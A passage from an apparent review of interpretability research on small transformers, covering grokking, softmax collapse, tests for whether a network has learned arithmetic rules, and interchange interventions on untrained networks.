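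These results don't contradict Wang's. Wang compared Muon with AdamW rather than SGD, and held out pairs at random, so every number still appeared in many training pairs. Dragutinović and colleagues held out whole categories. A Muon-trained network could do well on Wang's test and still handle related cases separately. Dragutinović and colleagues also point out that SGD's simplicity bias can do harm. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding a pixel to each picture that revealed the label. The SGD-trained classifiers relied on the digit's shape more than the Muon-trained ones when the pixel was faint, but less when it was bright.

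### Accurate networks with different algorithms

Architecture can affect which algorithm a network learns, even when accuracy is the same. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) varied network width and attention strength, meaning how much the attention weights could depend on the input. As these settings changed, the learned algorithm switched sharply between the clock, which multiplies the coordinates of a and b, and the pizza, which adds them. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza in parallel, and some used more complicated methods.

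One copy of the pizza algorithm is not enough because it works poorly on some pairs of inputs. At frequency k, the numbers a and b are points on a unit circle separated by an angle of 2πk(a − b)/p. Adding their coordinates gives a point whose distance from the centre is twice the absolute value of the cosine of half that angle. If a and b lie nearly opposite each other, the sum is close to the centre and gives little information about the answer. Modulo 59, a pair that differs by 29 gives a distance of 0.05 at frequency 1 but 0.78 at frequency 15. A second copy at another frequency can therefore handle pairs on which the first is weak.

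If some copies haven't formed yet in a partly trained model, errors should cluster at particular differences between a and b. An analyst who expected the clock algorithm could mistake that regular pattern for stored answers or noise.

The clock and pizza algorithms look more alike at a higher level of description. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, McCracken and colleagues found a group of neurons with frequency 15. Its wave repeats every 59/15 (about 3.93) numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to a number *a* also responds strongly to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. Each group narrows the answer down to numbers spaced at roughly regular intervals, and only the right answer fits every group. McCracken and colleagues found the same approximate process of elimination in a clock network.

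Whether an explanation still holds after the architecture changes thus depends on how detailed the explanation is. An account of how attention combines the coordinates may apply to only one kind of network, while an account of how the groups of neurons single out an answer may apply to both.

### When rounding errors stop training

A network can also fail to learn the rule because of the way computers store numbers. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) studied training without weight decay or other regularisation. After a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by making its logits larger, without changing any answers.

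The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the right answer's logit is 25 higher than each of its 112 rivals. If the right answer's term is scaled to 1, the rivals' terms add up to about 0.0000000016. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding this to 1 still gives 1. The computed probability is then exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0 on that pair, and the right answer's logit no longer gets a training signal. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

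"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" shows that softmax collapse prevents grokking and that avoiding it lets networks grok without regularisation. One remedy, StableMax, replaces softmax with a function that doesn't cause the problem. Another, ⊥Grad, changes the training step so that the network can't lower its loss merely by scaling up its outputs.

A circuit analysis of a collapsed network could correctly describe what the network had memorised. It wouldn't show that the architecture can't learn the rule or that the task has no compact solution, since changing the numerical method might be enough for the rule to emerge. Lee guarded against rounding errors in the softmax by calculating the AdamW networks' loss in 64-bit arithmetic. Fourteen of those networks still failed to generalise, so these errors are unlikely to explain every failure.

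### Training for too long

Stopping training too early can leave a circuit half-formed, but continuing for too long can also do damage. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) continued training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 long after it had grokked. Average held-out accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. That is still far above chance, which is below 1% on this task, although they write in the abstract that accuracy fell to chance. They call this decline anti-grokking. It happened without any change in the data, unlike the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced by removing training pairs.

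Prakash and Martin compared checkpoints from before grokking, at peak accuracy and after the later collapse, with held-out accuracies of 13%, 100% and 60%. The same three frequencies were strongest in the embedding at all three checkpoints, but their combined share of its strength was 28%, 89% and 12%, respectively. A researcher who listed only the strongest frequencies would see no difference between the three networks.

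The paper's own figures don't support its claim that the attention keys, the vectors that help determine how much weight each number receives, stayed tightly focused on those frequencies after the collapse. The three frequencies hold about 14% of the keys' strength in the collapsed network, compared with 89% at the peak. The keys' largest eigenvalue, a measure of how much they vary between numbers, also grew by a factor of 43 to 94, depending on the head. Prakash and Martin rule out attention as the cause because each head still treats the two input positions alike, but a head can do that and still give weight to the wrong numbers.

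They suggest that the network forgot the rule, but the rotation circuit may still have been working. For each distance between a candidate answer and the right one, they averaged the network's logits over all pairs. If the network adds by rotation, this average is a sum of cosines. The strongest cosine was about seven times larger after the collapse than at the peak. The circuit's output may therefore have been lost among even larger disturbances that vary from pair to pair and cancel out in the average. Deleting everything except the three frequencies and measuring held-out accuracy again would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test.

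One warning sign of the collapse requires no test data. Prakash and Martin shuffle the entries of each weight matrix and look for eigenvalues far larger than random entries would produce, which they call correlation traps. They found none before grokking or at the peak, and nearly five per matrix after the collapse. The traps indicate that something has gone wrong with the weights, but they can't be used to identify which circuit has changed.

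It is unclear how common such collapses are. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, a network without weight decay collapsed over ten million steps, while one with a small amount of weight decay lost only a little accuracy. The paper doesn't state the transformer's optimiser or weight decay, so it's hard to tell whether ordinary settings would have prevented its collapse.

### Learning-rate decay and early stopping

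Most large training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) searched systematically for good schedules and found that the best shape depends strongly on weight decay, but it judged schedules by loss. None of the studies discussed here compared the circuits of networks trained identically except for whether the learning rate decayed.

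In Wang's experiments, a lower learning rate delayed the first crossing but shortened the gap between it and the stable crossing, so lowering the rate after a network has grokked might help it stay accurate. Lowering it too soon might have the opposite effect, because AdamW's weight decay is proportional to the learning rate. At a tenth of the rate, weights that don't help fit the data take ten times as long to shrink. If the rate drops before weight decay has removed the network's stored answers, training could end with those answers still outweighing a working circuit.

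Checkpoints give indirect evidence about early stopping. When the learning rate is constant, a checkpoint from step 5,000 is the same network that stopping the run there would produce. Nanda and colleagues' checkpoints therefore show that stopping early on their task, at any point over a span of thousands of passes, would leave a developing rotation circuit alongside stored answers. This doesn't hold when the learning rate decays. A checkpoint saved halfway through such a run has trained almost entirely at high rates, whereas a shorter run that finishes its schedule at the same step has also trained at low ones. The two networks could therefore have different circuits after the same number of updates.

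## How can one check that a model has learned the rule?

Training choices can change what a network learns, so a researcher has to check what each network can do before analysing it. Most circuit studies report a single accuracy figure as this check. Both the figures and the reasons for accepting them vary widely.

### Where published studies began

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a branching tree to a chosen end point. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduced the John-and-Mary task to six name symbols and trained tiny networks on it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both. *MIB* (Mueller,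 Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, paired existing language models with four kinds of task. The table compares these with three studies described earlier.

| Study | Accuracy of the models analysed | Inputs behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 100% | every held-out pair |
| Adhikari | 100% | all 60 possible sequences, all used in training |
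| Quirke and colleagues | at most 9 errors | 1 million questions |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | 99.7% | 15,000 unseen trees |
| Heimersheim and Hobbhahn | 98.6% | all 12,769 pairs |
| Mueller and colleagues, circuit track | 71–100% | 50 to 1,188 questions per task |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 4–99% | arithmetic prompts; circuit search on correct answers only |

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that their network must generalise to do well on new trees, because the 150,000 trees it trained on are a small fraction of all possible ones. This makes a lookup table implausible, but a network can generalise without following one procedure throughout. They found that the network starts at the goal and climbs the tree one level per layer, for at most five steps. For longer paths, it also climbs from several other nodes in parallel and merges the results. When that isn't enough, it checks whether the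 nodes below its current position are end points and makes an informed guess. The 99.7% accuracy therefore includes some answers that the network did not get by tracing the path.

Mueller and colleagues say that a model should be able to do a task well for an analysis to be meaningful, but they don't specify how accurate it must be. The benchmark's circuit track includes Llama-3.1 8B on the names task, where it scores 71%, but leaves out Qwen-2.5 0.5B on easy science questions, where it scores 73%. These scores count an answer as right only if it is the model's most probable next token. If the right answer only has to be more probable than the other options offered, Llama's score on the names task rises to 100%. On that measure, every model-task pairing in the track scores at least 79%, and every pairing left out scores at most 73%. This comparison excludes arithmetic, where two models are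 missing because they split numbers into digits. A cut-off of 75% would reproduce the selection.

Mueller and colleagues add that a model should also do well on the altered questions used for interventions. Qwen answered all of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions about colours correctly, but got only 52% right when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. The benchmark still includes Qwen on this task. A second track, which looks for particular variables inside models, includes Gemma-2 2B on two-digit addition, where its accuracy is 65%. That track discards every example the model gets wrong, so its results apply only to questions the model answers correctly.

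None of these accuracy levels comes from an experiment that varied accuracy and checked when the analysis stopped being reliable. Quirke and colleagues had suitable models for such an experiment. Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. An automated search found components for the same sub-tasks, in a workable order, in all 27 of the accurate models that handle addition. They make this claim only for the accurate models, so the other 17 might lack the circuit, or they might have it alongside something that causes errors. Until someone runs that comparison, the thresholds in this literature are conventions. The 95% and 99% marks in grokking studies are also conventions, but they are used to date a rise in accuracy.

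### What an error-free test shows

Suppose a model gives wrong answers on a share ε of inputs. The chance that it makes no errors on n random tests is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn), which falls to 5% when εn is about 3. So if a model makes no errors on n random tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n.

A model can score 100% on a test set and still make errors on other inputs. The public test set for MIB's colour questions has 50 items, so a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of about 6%. A perfect score on 10,000 five-digit additions is consistent with an error rate of 0.03%. There are ten billion such additions, so up to three million of them could be wrong.

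By a similar calculation, a model that makes nine errors on a million test inputs could have a true error rate as high as about 16 per million. Quirke and colleagues describe models that pass their test as 99.999% accurate, but a model that only just passes could be 99.9984% accurate. That difference hardly matters for most purposes. The bound has more important limitations. It holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and it is an average over all of them, so the remaining errors may all belong to one kind of input.

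In a small domain, such as the 12,769 pairs of modular addition or Adhikari's 60 sequences, a researcher can test every input and doesn't need to estimate accuracy from a sample. But Adhikari put all 60 sequences in every training batch, so the evidence against a lookup table has to come from the circuit analysis. If there is a held-out set, reporting its errors separately from the training errors shows how well the network handles unseen inputs.

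### A carry through every column

Addition of five-digit numbers shows how errors can go unnoticed. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in the units column, 45 add up to 10 or more and produce a carry. A carry passes through a higher column if the digits there add up to exactly 9, which 10 of the 100 pairs do. In 55,555 + 44,446, for instance, the units produce a carry that passes through all four higher columns to give 100,001.

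The chance of this in a random sum is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 4.5 in 100,000. A model that gets every such sum wrong and all others right scores 99.9955%. A random test of 10,000 sums contains no such sum about 64% of the time, and the model then gets a perfect score. A researcher would need about 67,000 random sums for a 95% chance of including at least one.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found a failure of this kind in a one-layer transformer trained on about 1.8 million sums. They worked out the algorithm it uses. The network writes the leading digit first, so it has to account for carries from the right before it has written the digits there. For each digit of the answer, it adds the two digits in that column, then adds 1 if the next column to the right produces a carry, or if that column adds up to 9 and the one to its right produces a carry. It doesn't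 use any columns farther right. Quirke and Barez therefore predicted that the network would fail when a carry had to pass through two or more columns, as in 445 + 555, and their tests confirmed it.

The paper's pseudocode can be used to calculate how often the network should fail. An error needs a carry followed by two columns that each add up to 9, and in a five-digit sum the carry can start in any of three columns. That gives 3 × 0.45 × 0.1², or 1.35% of random sums. The later paper reports 99% accuracy for this network, which fits that estimate. It also describes the network as using only the carry from the column immediately to the right, but that procedure would fail on about 17% of sums. An accuracy figure can therefore help to choose between two explanations of the same network.

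Quirke and Barez's loss figures show that sorting by case type works only if the types are fine enough. One of their three types covered every sum in which a carry passes through one or more columns that add up to 9. That type had the lowest final training loss of the three, below 0.001, even though it contained the sums the network could not do. Quirke and Barez considered the final figures uninformative because the types occurred at such different frequencies, but their graphs of the loss during training did show the problem. They also wrote more than 100 test questions by hand, listing simple and cascading carries separately.

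In the later study, Quirke and colleagues first tried to fix the one-layer network. Training it on more examples with long carries made it learn faster but didn't lower the final loss. Adding attention heads didn't help either, but adding a second layer did. The failure therefore came at least partly from the network's design rather than from a shortage of examples.

The accurate two-layer networks sort columns into three classes: those that certainly carry, those that certainly don't, and those that add up to 9, which carry only if the column to their right does. In 555 + 448, the units certainly carry, while the tens and hundreds each add up to 9. The carry from the units makes the tens carry, which makes the hundreds carry. By working this out first, the network can write the leading 1 of 1,003 before any other digit.

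If the million test questions were random five-digit sums, about 45 would involve a carry through all four higher columns. A model that got all of these wrong would exceed the limit of nine errors, so the test is strict enough to catch this fault for five digits. The test is much weaker for ten digits, because fewer than one sum in two billion involves a carry through all nine higher columns, and a million random questions would almost certainly include none. Quirke and colleagues therefore needed to check such sums deliberately, and they report that their models solve examples such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448.

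They also built 60% of the training data around the difficult cases they had found. One that would have been hard to find by random testing was subtracting a number from itself, where an early model wrote −000000 instead of +000000. With six digits, this case occurs once in a million random questions, so a test of a million would miss it more than a third of the time. Rare cases that nobody has thought of may be just as hard to find, which is a reason to derive case types from the rule as well as from observed errors.

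### Accuracy by case type

The rule for addition gives a complete list of carry patterns to test. Before any carry is added, the two digits in each column add up to at most 8, exactly 9, or at least 10. In the units column the first two cases are equivalent, because no carry can arrive from the right. Five-digit addition therefore has 2 × 3⁴ = 162 patterns. Testing 300 sums of each pattern takes 48,600 questions, and an error-free result puts the error rate below about 1% within each pattern. The pattern in which a carry starts in the units column and passes through every other column contains only 450,000 sums, so a researcher could test all of them.

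*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) combines this kind of sorting with ablation. It divides three-digit sums into five groups by carry pattern and extends the analysis to four digits. In one four-digit network, switching off the final MLP reduced accuracy at one digit of the answer to zero on all sums that needed a carry there. When the researchers added the missing 1 by hand, accuracy at that digit was 100%. The network could still add the digits without the MLP, which had supplied the carry. An overall score would have shown only that the network had become less accurate.

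### Withheld categories

When researchers choose held-out inputs at random, the training set usually contains many similar inputs. Withholding a whole category is a harder test. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction but left out the four of the 200 possible expressions that combined 5 with 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5).

| Parameters | Addition, all 100 | Subtraction, all 100 | Withheld expressions |
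|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100% | 100% | 40 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.63 million | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 |

The 98% score includes the two in every 100 expressions that were withheld from training, so the three larger models got every expression they had trained on right and every withheld one wrong. Testing them only on the training expressions would have given a score of 100%. Barron and White conclude that the larger models memorised the table, while the smallest had too little capacity to do so and had to find some structure in it.

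The failures are better evidence than the success. Each of the four withheld expressions was tried ten times, so "40 of 40" covers only four different questions, and the 3/n rule doesn't apply to the repeats. Barron and White also tested each model every 250 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best combined score, which included results on the withheld expressions. The smallest model therefore had about 120 chances to get them right. It reached 100% several times, so its success probably wasn't due to a single lucky checkpoint, but a withheld category should not be used to choose the checkpoint it is meant to test.

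Researchers also have to decide which category to withhold before training. If a network has already trained on every kind of input, they must train a new one without that category. The result is then evidence about the training method, and the original network may have learned something different. The outcome can vary with the optimiser, as Dragutinović and colleagues found with sequences whose skip never appeared in training.

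### Longer inputs

Barron and White gave their smallest model additions and subtractions with numbers up to 19, excluding any it could have seen in training. It got none of the additions right and 4.75% of the subtractions. They take this to mean that it had not learned a general procedure for arithmetic. But the model had never received a two-digit number as input, so it may have known the rule but failed to read the question. The result refutes any claim that the model can add numbers up to 19, but not the claim that it can add single digits, which a researcher can settle by checking all 100 sums.

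A model's errors on longer inputs can be more useful than its accuracy. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) examines models that had to extrapolate to 20-digit sums. Almost all of their failures came on sums with at least three carries, at least two of them consecutive. More carries than that made no further difference. The wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly in the first two places. The models could therefore do much of the calculation, and the pattern suggests that the fault lies in how they handle carries.

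Some rules can't be tested on longer inputs. In modular addition, each number is a single symbol, and a network trained on p = 113 has no symbol for 113 or above.

### Several networks and several checkpoints

Training several networks from different starting weights tests the training method, and the number of networks limits the conclusion just as the number of questions does. In Lee's experiment, 14 of 512 networks never learned modular addition. At that failure rate, a set of ten networks would include no failures about 76% of the time. Even eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

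Separately trained networks can also share a fault, so their agreement is not evidence that their algorithm is correct. Quirke and Barez trained a second one-layer network with a different starting point and a different optimiser, and it failed on long carries too. The agreement does support the claim that such networks tend to arrive at one algorithm.

For a particular network, repeating the tests on later checkpoints is more informative, because held-out accuracy can rise above a threshold and fall below it again before it stays above it.

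### Does the model track the underlying state?

Some tasks require a model to keep track of a situation as it changes, such as the position of a taxi or the pieces on a board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking each next step is too lenient for such tasks. Many turns are legal at many street corners, so a model can nearly always choose a legal one with only a poor idea of where it is. They proposed two tests that compare whole continuations:

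- Two sequences that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. If the model accepts a continuation after one and rejects it after the other, it is treating one state as two.
- Two sequences that lead to different states should differ in the continuations they allow. If the model accepts the same ones after both, it is treating two states as one.

Addition written from the units upwards is a simple example, because only the carry has to be remembered from one column to the next. If the units are 5 + 7 or 8 + 6, the carry is 1, and a model should continue identically in both cases. If the units are 2 + 3, the carry is 0. When the tens are 4 and 5, the next digit must be 0 in the first two cases and 9 in the third. A model that passes both tests, continuing identically when the carries match and differently when they don't, handles the carry correctly regardless of which digits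 produced it.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but some did badly on the two tests, and the street maps reconstructed from their routes contained impossible streets. The models also failed more often when forced to take detours. Like the other tests of behaviour, the two tests need a known rule, because the researcher must know which sequences lead to the same state. They also rely on sampled sequences, so they can miss a rare state, just as a test of addition can miss a rare carry.

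### Signals inside the network

Recognising a learned rule from a network's internals would avoid testing so many inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes checking whether a model uses the same circuit for different versions of a task. Sun divided the addition of two numbers into 64 sub-tasks, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. For each sub-task, Sun measured how much removing each of Gemma-2 2B's roughly 79,000 connections changed the model's performance. Once the connections are ranked by importance, one can compare any two sub-tasks by the correlation between their rankings.

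The sub-tasks fell into about five groups. Sums with a longer first number relied on somewhat different connections from sums with a longer second number. A model that had learned addition would not need to treat these differently, because the order of the numbers does not affect the sum. Gemma's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Such differences in connections are a useful warning sign, but the evidence is correlational, because Sun did not change the circuit's stability to see whether accuracy changed too.

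A stable circuit can also be consistently wrong. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network fails on long carries because it applies the same limited procedure to every sum. Rare cases also hardly affect the measure, because Sun's definition weights sub-tasks by how often they occur. If sums with a carry through all five columns formed their own sub-task, a completely different circuit for them would change the average correlation by less than 0.0002. A change of circuit doesn't always mean failure, either. Brinkmann and colleagues' network uses different mechanisms for short and long paths and rarely makes a mistake.

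Other signals are meant to show that a network is about to generalise. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) groups a network's internal states for held-out inputs, taken just before the output layer, by correct answer. It then divides the average squared distance between the centres of the groups by the average squared distance of the states from the centre of their own group. This ratio rises as states with the same answer cluster more tightly. Golwala treats it as a sign of coming generalisation when it reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

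In eight networks trained on multiplication modulo 97, the flag came between 500 and 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95%. An older signal, the sum of the weights' norms, changed only after accuracy had reached 95%. But the flag does not show that a network has learned the rule. In five other runs, accuracy 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7.1% to 99.3%. When Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth at the flag, two of three networks had not reached 95% by step 20,000.

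The lead disappeared when networks trained on more of the data. With 40% of the pairs, accuracy reached 95% at step 3,000 and the flag came at step 3,500. Golwala suggests that the internal change and the rise in accuracy happen together when data are plentiful. A simpler explanation is that the measure takes its baseline at step 3,000, so it cannot raise a flag earlier. Calculating the measure also requires the correct answers for held-out inputs, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. The detector therefore can't replace a test, though it may help to decide which checkpoints to save.

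The progress measures that Nanda and colleagues used are more specific because they track a known circuit, but someone has to find that circuit first. Quirke and colleagues directly tested whether they had found the right components. They kept 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit addition network and replaced the others with their average activity. The reduced network retained 94% of the original accuracy, while a random set of 48 retained none. This is good evidence that the components they identified perform most of the computation. It is weaker evidence about rare carries, because the missing 6% is more than a thousand times larger than the share of sums in which a carry passes through every column.

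### An order for the checks

The cheapest tests should come first, because a failure in one of them may make the later ones unnecessary or show where to look.

1. State the rule and the domain. Before looking inside the network, list the case types that the rule implies, and add any others that early errors suggest.
2. Test every input if the domain is small enough. Otherwise, choose the largest error rate that would be acceptable and run at least three divided by that rate in random tests. Keep training and held-out results separate.
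3. Test each case type separately, generating rare cases deliberately. If the task involves a changing state, compare sequences that lead to the same state and sequences that lead to different ones.
4. Repeat these tests on later checkpoints, to make sure that the result is not a temporary peak.
5. If the claim extends beyond the training range, test longer inputs or larger numbers and sort the errors by type.
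6. If the claim is that this kind of training produces the rule, train several networks from different starting weights. Withhold a whole category from the start, and don't use it to choose settings or checkpoints.
7. Analyse the circuit, since equally accurate networks can use different algorithms, and run the same analysis on an untrained network as a control. Then use the proposed algorithm to predict which inputs the network should get wrong, and test those.

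A network that fails at step 2 or 3 may still be worth analysing, but the claim has to be narrower. Quirke and Barez could claim only that their network adds five-digit numbers correctly unless a carry has to pass through two or more columns, and their account of the circuit explained this exception.

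## Do interpretability methods also find the algorithm in models that cannot do the task?

An untrained network has random weights, so it can't have learned an algorithm. If a method finds the algorithm there anyway, finding it in a trained network is weak evidence that training produced it. Researchers have tested several methods on untrained networks, and the results depend largely on how much freedom the method has to fit the network.

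### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a framework for stating when a network implements a simpler algorithm. Each intermediate variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing either one must have the same effect on the output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on an equality task. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, each a short list of random numbers. The right answer is "true" when (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), meaning both pairs match or neither does.

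A natural algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then outputs "true" if L and R agree. An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the same steps.

1. Choose a base input and a source input. Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C), so L is false and R is true, and the source is (D, D, E, F), so L is true and R is false. The right answer to both is "false".
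2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activity of one layer.
3. In the base run, replace the part of the activity that supposedly stores L with the same part from the source run. Then run the remaining layers.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. L is now true and R is still true, so the algorithm answers "true".
5. Check whether the network's new answer is also "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. In this example, the network can't give the algorithm's answer by repeating its answer to either input, because both of those answers are "false". With two possible answers, guessing gives an IIA of 50%.

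### Where the network stores a variable

Step 3 requires knowing which part of the layer stores L. Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why looking for a particular group of neurons can mislead. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the sum of the neurons' values exceeds 1.8.

| Input (p, q) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
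|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| (0, 1), with neuron 1 taken from (1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |

The network gets every ordinary input right but fails the swap in the bottom row, where changing p from 0 to 1 should make the answer "true". Undoing the rotation before the swap fixes this, because the first coordinate is then exactly p and the second exactly q. Swapping the first coordinate and restoring the rotation gives the activity for (1, 1).

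An alignment map generalises this rotation. It is an invertible function that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each variable. The researcher swaps values in the new coordinates, then converts the result back with the inverse function. Geiger and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and use gradient descent to find the map that gives the highest IIA.

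They allowed only rotations, which are linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities. A linear map can isolate a variable only if the network stores it along fixed directions. A non-linear map, which can itself be a neural network, can find variables stored in more complicated ways, but it may also compute a variable that the original network never computed.

Geiger and colleagues applied linear maps to a three-layer network that solved the equality task perfectly. They tested three algorithms that all give the right answer to every input. The table shows the results for 16 neurons per layer and the largest swaps they tried in that network.

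| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Unlike the network's accuracy, IIA can distinguish these algorithms. The middle row should also score well, because a network that checks both pairs also checks the left one. The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the map.

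Geiger and colleagues also tested untrained networks, which scored 50% on the task. Linear maps could not raise IIA in small networks, but they could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input's 16 numbers. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the search cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. The results from small networks support this, but those from wide networks suggest that even a linear map can exploit random structure if there is enough of it.

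### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that IIA becomes uninformative if the map can be any invertible function. Their theorem states that any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
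- In every layer, there is some activity that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that carries out the algorithm, leaving the network only to output the result. Because every input produces distinct activity, each of the map's new coordinates can hold enough information to identify the input. A swap then combines coordinates from different inputs, usually in a way that no ordinary run produces. The map can convert such a combination into any unused activity, so the proof defines it to produce activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

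The assumption that the network solves the task is needed for runs without a swap, where the map and its inverse cancel out, so the map cannot correct the network's answer. In their main text, Sutter and colleagues call this assumption reasonable because evaluating a network that fails the task would be impractical. They give a better reason in the appendix, that an algorithm that solves a task can't be an abstraction of a network that doesn't.

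### High scores on untrained and failing networks

Their experiments do not make the assumption. On the equality task, they fitted non-linear maps to three-layer networks with random weights, and the best of five runs reached an IIA of over 80%, about 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the John-and-Mary task. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving the object is the first or second one named. Only the two largest models learned the task. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31M and 70M models, but less well than with the untrained ones. They suggest that the activity of small models becomes concentrated in a few directions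 late in training, which makes the necessary information harder to extract.

The 410M model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say this might incline one to trust linear maps, but add that they cannot formally justify the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so these maps too may have learned part of the task.

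A low linear IIA in a failing model is also ambiguous. The early layers may compute the variable correctly even though the later layers cannot yet use it, much as happens with the bridge in He, Zhang and colleagues' two-step task.

A map can score well on a network that fails the task because IIA need not include the network's answers on ordinary runs, where nothing is swapped. In the equality experiments, every test item involved a swap. Sutter and colleagues report accuracy without swaps separately. By their definition, a network that fails the ordinary runs does not implement the algorithm, whatever its IIA.

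Two more tests would help show what the map contributes. The first uses the same input as base and source, which leaves the activity unchanged, so the score is the network's ordinary accuracy. The second, as in causal scrubbing, swaps activity between different inputs for which the variable has the same value. The network should then keep its original answer, even if that answer is wrong. IIA, however, is higher when the map corrects the error, because it measures how well the network matches the algorithm. In a partly trained model, a higher IIA can therefore accompany a less faithful explanation.

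### Does overfitting explain these scores?

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

In one of their experiments, on the algorithm that stores the first object, the non-linear map stayed near 50% when trained on 1.28 million swaps. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those same swaps. It could memorise a small set, but training did not find the perfect map that the theorem guarantees exists.

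This limit does not explain the 80% IIA on untrained equality networks. The objects are random lists of numbers, so the map could not have succeeded on the test set by memorizing particular objects. More plausibly, the networks' activity still contained enough information about the objects for the map to learn to compare them.

The limit explains much more of the result for language models. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names, they could not find a working map for the untrained 410M model. For the fully trained model, a non-linear map still gave perfect IIA and a linear one did reasonably well. In their discussion, they describe this experiment as a general failure to handle new names, but their appendix shows that only the untrained model failed. The difference between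 the two models is good evidence that training gave the model a way to represent the sentence pattern that doesn't depend on particular names.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. Sutter and colleagues repeated the main experiment on 410M models trained from other starting weights. One of these learned the task, but they found no good map for it, which they attribute mainly to poor training of the map. On the untrained 31M model, the map's loss stayed flat between about steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly fell. They call this pattern grokking, although only the map was learning, because the model's weights were frozen. If they had stopped the search at step 5,000, the untrained model would have looked like a successful control.

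Testing on new inputs also doesn't ensure that IIA picks out the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one of two equivalent procedures on a logic task with three pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One procedure checks, for each outer pair, whether it and the middle pair both match, then combines the two results with OR. The other checks whether at least one outer pair matches, then uses AND to combine that result with whether the middle pair matches.

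The networks had been trained to use a known procedure, so the results could be checked against it. In the second layer, the correct procedure scored nearly perfectly with linear maps, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. Both networks were over 99.9% accurate, so an overly flexible map can make an analysis unreliable even when the network has fully learned its task.

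### Probes and sparse autoencoders

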